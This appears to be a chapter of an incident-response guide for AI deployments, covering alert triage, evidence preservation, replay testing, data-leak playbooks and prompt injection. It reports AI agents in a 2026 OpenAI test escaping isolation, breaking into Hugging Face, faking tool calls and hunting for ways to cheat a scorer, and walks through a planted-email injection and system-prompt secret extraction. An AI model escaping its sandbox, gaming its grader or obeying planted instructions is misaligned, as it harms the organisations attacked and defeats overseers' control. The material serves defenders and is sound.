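Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

- Malicious requests flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Total: 10,094 alerts, of which 95 (0.9%) are real

A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 99% accurate, but reviewing one day's alerts at three minutes each would take 505 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Most teams would soon start closing alerts without reading them.

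A more sensitive detector would barely help, because catching every attack would add only five real alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, leaving 195 alerts, about half of them real. But this is hard to do with free text, where customers joke, quote and paste in whatever they like.

It is easier to put the detector where attacks are concentrated. Suppose people try to use the refund tool in 2,000 requests a day, and 20 of those requests are malicious. The same detector, applied only there, raises about 39 alerts, 19 of them real. The team could also count alerts by account. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 users who send about ten each, apart from four attackers who send 25 malicious requests each. If the team looks only at accounts with three or more alerts in a day, it will flag all four attackers and about 11 honest users.

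That last figure is accurate only if false alarms occur at random, and they don't. A teacher preparing a lesson on phishing may trigger the detector repeatedly. The rule also misses an attacker who spreads 100 requests over 100 accounts. Adding another classifier has a similar weakness, since two language models that read the same text may well make the same mistakes. Checking a different kind of evidence, such as which records the tool opened, is likely to help more.

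The shop could require a flagged customer to confirm a change of address with a code sent to their phone, so a person doesn't need to read every alert. This takes honest customers a few seconds, which is proportionate for an alert that has a 1% chance of being real.

### What to save before limiting the system

Once an alert looks real, the engineer will want to contain the system, but some ways of doing so destroy evidence. Wiping the assistant's memory, for instance, deletes the planted note that may have caused the incident. CoSAI therefore tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, including the vector store (the database of embeddings) and the model weights.

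| Save | What can destroy it | Why investigators need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full context and raw output | Automatic deletion of old logs | They contain the leaked data or the planted text |
| Sampling settings and version numbers | An emergency change to the configuration | The fault may appear at a different rate under other settings |
| Memory | A reset | A planted note may have come from a much earlier conversation |
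| Vector store and its documents | Removing a file and rebuilding the index | They show what retrieval could have found at the time |
| Weights and the files shipped with them | Rolling back to an older version | A tampered copy may be the only specimen |
| The agent's working files | Shutting down its temporary machine | They may include scripts, downloads and access tokens |

This advice can conflict with the need to stop the harm. If copying the vector store takes 20 minutes and a hijacked agent is sending 100 emails a minute, making the copy first would allow 2,000 more emails. The engineer should switch off the email tool, which takes seconds and deletes nothing, then make the copies before resetting or rolling back anything. In general, she should disconnect or pause a component rather than erase it.

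Each copy needs a hash and a note of who made it, when, and who has handled it since. The team should keep a protected list of the credentials it revokes, because another victim may later find the same ones. A deployer with a hosted model can't copy the weights, so it should send the provider a preservation request within the first hour.

### Which kind of incident is it?

With the copies made, responders can work through three comparisons.

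1. *Compare the output with the context.* If the output contains something that the recipient had no right to see, this is output leakage. Responders then look for the same information in the context, where it may be in a retrieved email, a memory note or a tool's result. If it isn't there, the model either memorised it during training or made it up, and somebody has to check whether it is true.
2. *Compare the deployed system prompt with the approved one.* Any difference means that somebody changed the instructions, by mistake or without permission. If the two are identical, responders read the rest of the context for text that could work as an instruction, which would point to prompt injection.
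3. *Compare the weights with their recorded hash.* If the hashes differ, the model in service isn't the one the organisation tested, because of either tampering or a botched update. If they match, nobody has altered the file since the test. Theft is still possible, since copying a file doesn't change it, so responders also check who has read or downloaded the weights.

Responders should make all three comparisons even when the first one gives a clear answer. In a hypothetical case, a customer called Anna complains that the assistant emailed her order history to an address she doesn't know. The history is in the context as the result of an order lookup, so this is output leakage. The system prompt is version 41, as approved. But the context also contains an old email, fetched by retrieval, with an instruction in white text to send recent orders to that address, so the incident is also prompt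 injection. If the shop had stopped after the first comparison, it would have apologised to Anna but left the email in the archive, where it could cause the same leak for other customers.

An incident may still have occurred when all three comparisons show no discrepancies. The model may have made an error, like the pharmacy chatbot that gave the wrong dose, or an agent may have done something nobody instructed it to do. The incident lead should therefore keep the case open under a provisional label until someone can explain what happened.

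### How serious is it?

CoSAI tells teams to triage by severity, how far the damage could spread, regulatory exposure and the effect on customers. The scale below is an invented example that uses similar criteria to sort incidents into levels. A business with other risks would set the levels differently.

| Level | Data reached | Actions taken | People affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing confidential | Wrong or odd text only | None outside the organisation |
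| 2 | Names, addresses, orders | A change that staff can undo | 1 to 100 |
| 3 | Health or payment data, working passwords | Money sent, data destroyed, or control taken of an internal system | 101 to 10,000 |
| 4 | Model weights, or keys to the whole system | An attack on another organisation, or danger to life | More than 10,000 |

The incident takes the highest level it reaches in any column, so an agent's attack on a hospital is a level 4 incident even if the agent has read no confidential data. If the harm is continuing, or nobody can tell whether it has stopped, the level goes up by one, to a maximum of 4.

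Anna's case starts at level 2 on all three counts. The case is level 3 while the assistant can still send email, which might mean waking the incident lead. It returns to level 2 once the engineer has switched off the email tool and confirmed that no messages are leaving. It would rise again if the logs showed that the assistant had sent out 400 other customers' orders.

Early on, the team won't know how many people are affected. It should start with the number whose data the assistant could have reached, and lower that number as evidence comes in. This will sometimes wake a manager unnecessarily, but if the team counts only confirmed victims, it will underestimate the severity of nearly every incident in the first hour.

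### Replaying the fault

The planted email was in the context when the assistant sent Anna's orders, but this doesn't prove that the email caused the assistant to send them. Investigators can test the connection by replay, which means running the recorded input again many times and counting how often the fault returns.

If the fault appears in a fraction *p* of responses, the chance of not seeing it in one run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, investigators need that number to be no more than 0.05, which gives

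n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Fault rate | Runs needed | Cost at 2 cents a run (invented price) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | $0.58 |
| 2% | 149 | $2.98 |
| 1% | 299 | $5.98 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $59.90 |

When the fault rate *p* is small, the number of runs needed is close to 3 divided by *p*. These runs cost very little for a short chat but can be expensive for an agent whose task takes hours. If 299 runs show no fault, the rate is probably below 1%, but even a rate of 0.5% would produce 25 faults a day in the shop's 5,000 daily conversations.

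To test whether the email was the cause, investigators run two versions of the input, one with the planted email and one with a harmless email of similar length in its place. If the assistant tries to send the orders in 45 of 300 runs with the planted email and in none of 300 with the harmless one, that is strong evidence that the planted email caused the behaviour. If the fault appeared about equally often in both versions, the investigators would have to look for another cause.

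Investigators have to do all this in a sealed copy of the application, where the tools return recorded results without taking any real action. Otherwise the test would send Anna's orders to the stranger another 45 times. The copy also needs the original model version and sampling settings. Some software lets investigators fix the seed, a number that determines the random draws, which may reproduce one particular response exactly. Fixing the seed doesn't help them estimate how often the fault occurs, because that takes many different draws. If the provider has withdrawn the model version, or changed the system while keeping the version name, a replay tests the new system and may show little about the old one.

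### The model's own explanation

The assistant can't reliably explain why it sent the orders. If asked, it will give a fluent answer that may be right, but it generates that answer from whatever is in the context now. It has no log of the computation that produced the earlier response, and in a fresh conversation it doesn't have the earlier text either. It may say yes to an engineer who asks "Did the email make you do it?" and also to a colleague who asks whether it was a database error. If the planted email is still in the context, it can influence the explanation too.

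Investigators should therefore check the explanation against the log. If the assistant writes that Anna asked for the orders to go to a new address, the log should contain a message from Anna asking for that. If there is no such message, the explanation is false, even if it sounds sensible.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which is called a chain of thought. This is better evidence of why a model acted than its later answers to investigators, because the model wrote it before the action and without a leading question. It is still model output, so it may be incomplete or misleading. Investigators relied on it heavily after the largest recorded incident of this kind.

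### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a benchmark on which models try to exploit software vulnerabilities, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out and looked on Hugging Face for help in passing the test.

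OpenAI had received warnings. According to its technical report on the incident, a security monitor raised an alert on 27 June about a port sweep, in which something probes many network addresses for ways in. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using an internal software server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the server, responders followed up another alert and found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.

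The monitoring worked, including ordinary network monitoring, but the responders misclassified the incident. They competently handled it as a compromised server but did not follow up on why agents were taking control of a server without being told to. On the invented scale above, the incident was level 3 on 5 July, and level 4 for as long as nobody could explain it. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of the message board or its significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

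Hugging Face detected the attack through its own monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security alerts. The team found the intrusion by connecting several alerts, none of which revealed it alone. The agents had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this one had taken longer.

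The team then used AI agents to analyse the whole log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the fuller reconstruction that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face's team had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents were using as a base. The team translated these logs into individual commands and matched them with Hugging Face's own platform records. Having both sources matters because investigators can use the victim's records to see what resulted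 from the attempts in the attacker's log.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Investigating an attack means submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the filters couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises teams not to assume their response tools will work on real attack material. Teams could test this in a drill by giving an old attack sample to the model they plan to use.

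Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents had attacked it when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitor at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity linked to an ExploitGym run. The next day, responders there found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left on an outside service. OpenAI says it asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account. Both companies had used AI in their analysis, but they identified the attacker by comparing lists of passwords and account names. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange as his favourite detail.

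By the definitions that federal agencies published that October, this was both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

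The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text), so METR's investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Safety filters also hindered this work until OpenAI supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. The analysis agents made errors that METR did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that it lied in the analysis, although the investigators saw no specific case of this.

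The records also had problems. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out. To see how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated from this that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any team with a large log can make the same check in an afternoon or two.

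Hugging Face and METR disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to cheat. METR's view is probably better supported, because METR could read the reasoning that preceded the agents' actions, while Hugging Face had to infer motive from the actions. The stolen files alone would not have settled the question. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a security company reports that it retrieved 510 of the 544 objects that the agents left in two public repositories, covering less than nine hours of a 108-hour campaign. It found nothing in them to distinguish the agents' tools from those of an attacker with much broader aims. OpenAI needs to know the motive to correct the training, although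 Hugging Face could shut the attackers out without knowing it.

Hugging Face's users mostly wanted to know whether the models they download were still safe. On 16 July the company reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. The second claim is stronger, because "verified" implies a check that could have failed, while finding "no evidence" depends on how hard the company looked. The disclosure does not describe how the team checked the models. According to the summary quoted by Schneier, the company had reached a firmer conclusion by 27 July: the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and the intrusion had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.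 A user who had recorded the hash of a downloaded model before 9 July could check that file without relying on either statement.

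## Responding when outputs leak confidential data

Hugging Face had platform records to check, so it could say that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. A model's replies are harder to trace because responders have to work out what the model wrote, who read it and where the text went afterwards, often from logs that cover only part of the period. They have to stop the leak first, and what they should switch off depends on how the confidential data got into the reply.

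### Five causes and five first moves

| Cause | What responders find | First move | What won't stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The application mixes up users' sessions or caches | Another user's data, which nothing in this conversation requested | Switch off the cache, or the service if it can't run without one | Changing the prompt |
| Retrieval ignores document permissions | A retrieved document that this user may not open | Cut that source off from retrieval | Telling the model to be discreet |
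| The system prompt contains a secret | Text that matches the system prompt | Revoke the password or key | Rewording the prompt |
| The model memorised training text | Real data that appears nowhere in the context | Filter the output | Deleting the original record |
| A sharing feature made the conversation public | An ordinary conversation on a public web page | Close the public pages | Removing only the search results |

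Prompt injection can also cause leaks. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) describes one example, EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft's Copilot. For these leaks, responders also need the prompt injection playbook.

A cache temporarily stores recent data so that the application doesn't have to query its database for every request. If the application returns the wrong entry, a user sees somebody else's data even though the model is working correctly.

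Permission failures in retrieval often start with the search index, which the application builds through an account that can open every document. If the application doesn't then check, for every request, whether the user may open each retrieved document, an intern who asks about pay can get an answer from the directors' salary file. The check must happen before the passage enters the model's context, because the model may not follow a system prompt instruction to withhold salaries.

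For the same reason, nobody should keep a secret in a system prompt. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models a random code and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI attacker steered by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of them. A deployer that finds a database password in its system prompt should assume someone has already read it.

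Memorised text is the hardest case to recognise because someone has to compare the reply with the training data or ask the provider to do so. When a sharing feature causes the leak, the reply itself is normal. The user clicks "share", the application puts a copy of the conversation at a separate web address, and the copy reaches more people than the user expected.

### The playbook in order

1. *Stop the path, not only the phrase.* If the furniture shop's assistant quotes a stranger's address, "14 Mill Lane", a filter for those words protects one customer and leaves every other email in the archive within reach. The engineer should cut off the archive. She can then ask for the invented canary customer's address in several ways, to check that no other route still leads to the archive.
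2. *Save the evidence.* Besides the context and the raw output, a leak investigation needs things that disappear quickly: the contents of the cache, the document permissions as they stood at the time, and the access logs of any public page. The engineer should copy the cache before emptying it.
3. *Find what the model disclosed, to whom and for how long.* The team needs one list of the people whose data leaked and another of the people who received it. The period begins with the change that caused the fault, which may be weeks before the first complaint. Replaying a test question against older versions of the application helps to find that date.
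4. *Purge the copies.* These may be in caches, conversation histories, memory notes, search indexes, automatic email summaries, support tickets, analytics systems and datasets that someone is collecting for the next round of training. The recipient's own conversation history is easy to forget. If the stranger's address stays there, the application will put it back into the context when the customer continues the chat. The team keeps one sealed copy as evidence.
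5. *Revoke exposed credentials.* This covers every password, key and access token that appeared in an output, including any that users had pasted into their own chats. Revocation comes fifth because scoping and purging usually turn up more credentials, but the team should revoke a working password the moment somebody recognises it. CoSAI accordingly lists revoking leaked keys as part of containment. The team then checks what each credential did between the leak and its revocation.
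6. *Decide whom to notify.* The people whose data leaked come first, followed by the recipients, whom the organisation can ask to delete what they saw. The team should separate confirmed cases from possible ones, because the two groups need different messages. The law sets some of the deadlines, so this decision can't wait until the purge is complete.

### ChatGPT in March 2023

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes in detail a leak through a cache. ChatGPT's servers reached the cache through a pool of shared connections. On each connection, requests went into one queue and answers came out of another. If a user's request ended early, after it entered the first queue but before its answer left the second, the answer stayed on the connection, and the next user of that connection could receive it.

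Usually the mismatch produced an error message, but sometimes the leftover data matched the type the next request expected, and the application displayed it to the wrong user. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI used. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests, which made mix-ups more likely.

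A fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other users' conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and, on further investigation, found that the same fault might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 and 10 a.m. These details included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. Some subscription confirmation emails had also gone to the wrong people.

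OpenAI stopped the leak immediately by taking ChatGPT offline. A filter on conversation titles would have missed the payment details. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. It also combined several data sources to identify the affected subscribers and notified them. When ChatGPT came back online, a few hours of conversation history were missing. Publishing how the leak happened was also useful because other companies used the same library.

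The account is weaker on scope. OpenAI gives a percentage but no number of people, and describes the number whose data somebody actually saw only as "extremely low". It also concedes that payment details might have leaked before 20 March, though it had confirmed no such case, so the leak may have begun before the nine hours when it was most frequent. As part of the repairs, OpenAI improved its logging to show when the fault occurred and confirm that it had stopped, so the earlier logs were presumably not good enough for either.

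### When the logs cover six hours out of nine

In a hypothetical case, a similar fault lasts nine hours in a service that handles 40,000 sessions an hour. The fault leaks data from 0.5% of those sessions. The detailed logs cover only the last six hours.

- All sessions: 9 × 40,000 = 360,000
- Affected sessions: 360,000 × 0.005 = 1,800
- Affected sessions in the six logged hours: 240,000 × 0.005 = 1,200
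- Affected sessions in the three unlogged hours: 120,000 × 0.005 = 600

The team can list all 1,200 sessions by searching the logs for those in which the data's owner and the recipient were different people. The 600 is an estimate, which assumes that the fault was as frequent in the first three hours, which were unlogged, as in the last six. Chance alone would change it by only about 50 in either direction. But if the rate was 2% just after the faulty update and fell later, the unlogged hours contain 2,400 affected sessions.

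The service can send each of the 1,200 a notice that says what leaked and when. If it stops there, about a third of the victims will never hear of the leak. It could also write to everyone who was active in the three unlogged hours, but 199 out of 200 of the extra notices would go to people whose data was safe. Many of them would worry for nothing, and some would take the next warning less seriously.

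Knowing the cause can narrow the group of sessions that may be affected. Suppose the engineers find that a session leaks only if its user cancelled a request, and that a separate network log recorded cancellations for all nine hours. If 2% of sessions include a cancellation, there are 2,400 such sessions in the unlogged hours, and the 600 affected sessions should be among them.

| Who gets a notice | Notices, one per session | Affected sessions covered | Chance that an extra notice goes to an affected person |
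| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identified sessions only | 1,200 | 1,200 of about 1,800 | No extra notices |
| Also every session in the unlogged hours | 121,200 | About 1,800 | 1 in 200 |
| Also unlogged sessions with a cancelled request | 3,600 | About 1,800 | 1 in 4 |

The team can test this rule on the hours it did log. If all 1,200 known cases include a cancellation, the rule probably misses fewer than 0.25% of cases, or one or two of the 600. The service should then send 1,200 notices that say "your data was disclosed" and 2,400 that say "your data may have been disclosed, and we can't tell". (The number of people will be a little lower, because some had several sessions.)

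If no second log exists, how to notify users depends on what leaked. For conversation titles, a notice on the website may be enough for the unlogged hours. For health or payment data, it is probably right to write to everyone active at the time, even though some of them will not have been affected. Either way, the service cannot announce that 1,200 people were affected, because that is only the number it could identify.

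### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. An administrator can label some of these "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that keeps labelled items away from Copilot. In early 2026 the rule stopped working for the Sent Items and Drafts email folders, and Copilot picked up labelled items from them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue".

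Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft issued its first alert 13 days later, on 3 February. The alerts seen by The Stack, in *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, show that Microsoft found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. On 20 February, 17 days after the first alert, the fix was still being deployed but had reached the majority of affected environments, according to TechInformed. The fault may have begun before 21 January, since The Stack notes that this could be the date of either the faulty update or the first complaints.

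Microsoft communicated badly about the fault. Its first alert referred to Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a problem with the quality of the summaries. The Stack suspects that this wording is why the fault went largely unnoticed for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer reported it. Another notice, which Willing quotes in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, did mention the confidential label. Even so, the writer at Office365ITPros, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, learned of the problem from a reader's comment, although the advisory covered his own organisation. TechInformed found no disclosure of how many customers or emails the fault involved.

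How much harm the Copilot incident did is disputed. Microsoft told The Stack that the user had written the emails and that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". If that is right, the incident was much less serious than the ChatGPT leak, in which strangers saw each other's data. But the label was supposed to stop Copilot from using the text at all. An employee who asks for a project summary and forwards it to a client may pass on a confidential sentence without recognising it. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with a DLP policy that had failed. Office365ITPros called for a post-incident report, which would be the obvious place to settle this.

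Customers couldn't repair Microsoft's code, but once they understood the alert, they could have prevented further exposure by turning Copilot Chat off for the staff with the most sensitive mail. They could also have tested whether Copilot disclosed confidential messages. The writer at Office365ITPros sent himself a confidential message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. The fix had already arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. An administrator could repeat this test, which takes a few minutes, for every folder after each major update. Microsoft could have done the same before release, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential mail.

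### Shared chats in search results

In 2025, ChatGPT conversations leaked through a feature that worked as designed. Users who created a link to a conversation could tick a box to make it discoverable, and text beside the box stated that this allowed the chat "to be shown in web searches", according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 of these conversations, but the true number was much larger. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a researcher's collection that includes what appear to be non-disclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts.

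Morris (2025) recounts in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI at first called the labelling of this option "sufficiently clear". OpenAI removed the option soon after Fast Company reported the problem. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and said that OpenAI was working to have the indexed chats removed from search engines. Removing the feature was the right decision, because a clearer warning would not have protected people who tick boxes without reading them. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, notes that a "material volume" of users had published their chats inadvertently.

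Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that 110,000 ChatGPT conversations were still readable in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, after nearly 50,000 had disappeared from Google. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said that OpenAI had not asked for the conversations to be excluded and that the archive would probably honour such a request. One email might therefore have removed the largest known set of remaining copies. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* shows that users of other companies' chatbots had the same problem.

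The failure has since recurred. In August 2025, Google also listed shared conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. In July 2026, Reddit users found that a particular search brought up shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude, at least 200 of them according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). The wallet keys show a limit of step 5, because Anthropic can't revoke them. Only the owner can protect the money, by moving it to another wallet, and must know about the leak to do so.

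Anthropic replied that users had chosen to make these pages public, that nobody could guess the addresses, and that it didn't give search engines a list of the pages. All of this may be true, and it is a plausible explanation of how Google found the pages, since somebody may have posted the links where a search engine could see them. But a person who sends a link to one colleague doesn't expect strangers to find it, and by 2026 the same misunderstanding had already occurred at OpenAI and xAI. Horne (2026), in *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, recalls a similar one at Meta, whose AI app posted shared conversations to a public feed.

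Taking a page out of a search index is also easy to get wrong. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell search engines not to open certain pages. It can separately mark a page "noindex", which tells them not to list it. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found both on Claude's share pages on 27 July, and the two conflict. A search engine that may not open the page never sees the "noindex" mark, yet it can still list the address if another site links to it. (The journal could not establish which settings were in place when Google first found the pages.)

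Responders should work in this order:

1. Delete the page, or put it behind a login.
2. If the page has to stay public, mark it "noindex".
3. Let search engines open the address, so that they can see the page has gone or read the mark.
4. Ask each search engine for urgent removal, and ask the web archives to exclude the address.
5. Search for a distinctive sentence from the conversation a few days later, on several search engines.

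### Why a disclosed output can't be recalled

By the time Nolan wrote about the Claude conversations, the search that had revealed them no longer worked, but many of the pages still opened for anyone who had the link. Deleting the pages would still have left the copies that readers had already saved. An organisation can delete only the copies it controls. It can ask an archive or a search engine for help, or ask a customer to destroy a screenshot, but it cannot check that the customer did.

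Purging also can't undo a private leak, though it reduces the number of future readers. When the furniture shop's assistant shows a stranger's address, the reply may be on the recipient's screen, in a phone notification and in a message to a friend within a minute. If an agent emailed the data, it is in someone else's mailbox.

Revoking a leaked password makes every copy of it worthless, but nothing similar can be done for a diagnosis, a home address or the terms of a contract. The organisation should therefore spend the first hours stopping the leak and warning people who can still protect themselves. It shouldn't tell anyone that it has "recovered" the data. It can accurately say that it has deleted its own copies, and name the other companies it has asked to do the same.

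### When the data is in the weights

A model may disclose memorised text again to any user who asks in the right way. There are three possible repairs.

| Repair | How quickly it works | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output filter | Minutes to hours | The data stays in the weights, and rewordings may get through |
| Removal from the training set, then retraining | Hours for a small adapted model, months for a large one | Nothing, if the team found every copy in the training data |
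| Machine unlearning | Hours to days | Possibly much of the data, in a form that is harder to extract |

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) appears to make a strong case for output filters. The researchers hid three secrets in a system prompt and let an AI attacker refine its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter that blocked outputs containing text from the system prompt had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

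That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring counted only such replies as leaks. A secret that the model spelled backwards, or with spaces between the letters, could have escaped both. Several of the authors also work for a company that sells tools for testing such defences. The result does show that an attacker can't persuade a simple program to ignore its rule, as they can a model, which is a good reason to use one to block passwords and account numbers.

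Memorised personal data is harder to filter because the model can paraphrase or translate it. The filter's list of forbidden text is also confidential, so the team should store it in coded form. Refusals can still show an attacker which name is on the list, if the assistant answers questions about invented patients but blocks the reply about a real one.

Of the three repairs, only retraining without the data is sure to remove it, provided the team finds every copy, including duplicates, quotations in other documents, and text that an older model generated from the same records. The cost and time required depend on which training run used the data. Suppose the furniture shop spent $400 and six hours training a ready-made model further (fine-tuning) on 40,000 customer emails. It can go back to the original model, remove the 300 emails that should never have been included, and repeat the fine-tuning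 the same day. If the data was in the original training set of a large model, retraining might cost the provider $50 million and take several months. The provider will almost certainly filter the output for now and leave the data out of its next model.

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining a model from scratch. The developer trains the existing model a little further to make it worse at producing the unwanted text, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. This changes what the model tends to write but doesn't necessarily erase the information from its weights.

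Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned material with little effort. Sometimes rewording the question is enough, and a short round of training on related text can bring back the rest. Even compressing the weights, which companies routinely do to make models cheaper to run, can undo the unlearning, because unlearning often changes each weight only slightly and rounding can return it to its earlier value. Some methods resist recovery better than others, but a failed attempt shows only that one recovery technique didn't work.

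A team that considers unlearning should therefore try to extract the data from the unlearned model before relying on it. In a hypothetical test, the shop gives its model the first half of each of the 300 emails and counts how many it completes correctly. The model completes 60 before unlearning and 3 afterwards, but a compressed copy of the unlearned model completes 41. The emails are still in the weights, and anyone who obtains the file could extract many of them.

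The choice then depends on who has access to the weights. For a model that users can only query through a website, a filter combined with unlearning may be an acceptable stopgap, because outsiders can't retrain or compress the model. A company that publishes its weights should withdraw the file and retrain, because users can remove a filter and use every technique for recovering unlearned data. People who have already downloaded the old version will still have it after the withdrawal.

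## Responding to prompt injection

When a planted email causes a leak, cutting off the assistant's access to the email archive stops the leak but leaves the email in place. The team still has to find any other planted text and undo what the assistant did because of it.

### From a planted email to an action

Anna's case, in which the furniture shop's assistant sent her order history to a stranger, follows the usual course of an indirect injection. With invented dates, it might go like this:

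1. On 3 March the attacker writes to the shop's support address. The visible text is a dull question about late orders, and white text below it contains the instruction to send order histories to an outside address. The email has no attachment, so the spam filter lets it through, and the application adds it to the archive's search index.
2. For three days nothing happens. On 6 March a customer asks about a late order, and retrieval fetches the email because it resembles the question. This is the *first exposure*, the first time the planted text enters a model's context. The model ignores the instruction, as it does in most conversations.
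3. On 24 March Anna asks a similar question, and this time the model follows the instruction. It requests an order lookup and then an email.
4. The application carries out both requests with the shop's credentials. The attacker has no right to see Anna's orders, but the assistant does while it is serving Anna, so every permission check succeeds.
5. The assistant answers Anna's question correctly. It may also save a note that she wants copies of her orders at the outside address, in which case the attack can continue after somebody deletes the email.

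The attacker needed only the shop's email address. Everything else came from the access that the shop had given its assistant.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at Aim Security found a similar path in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked.

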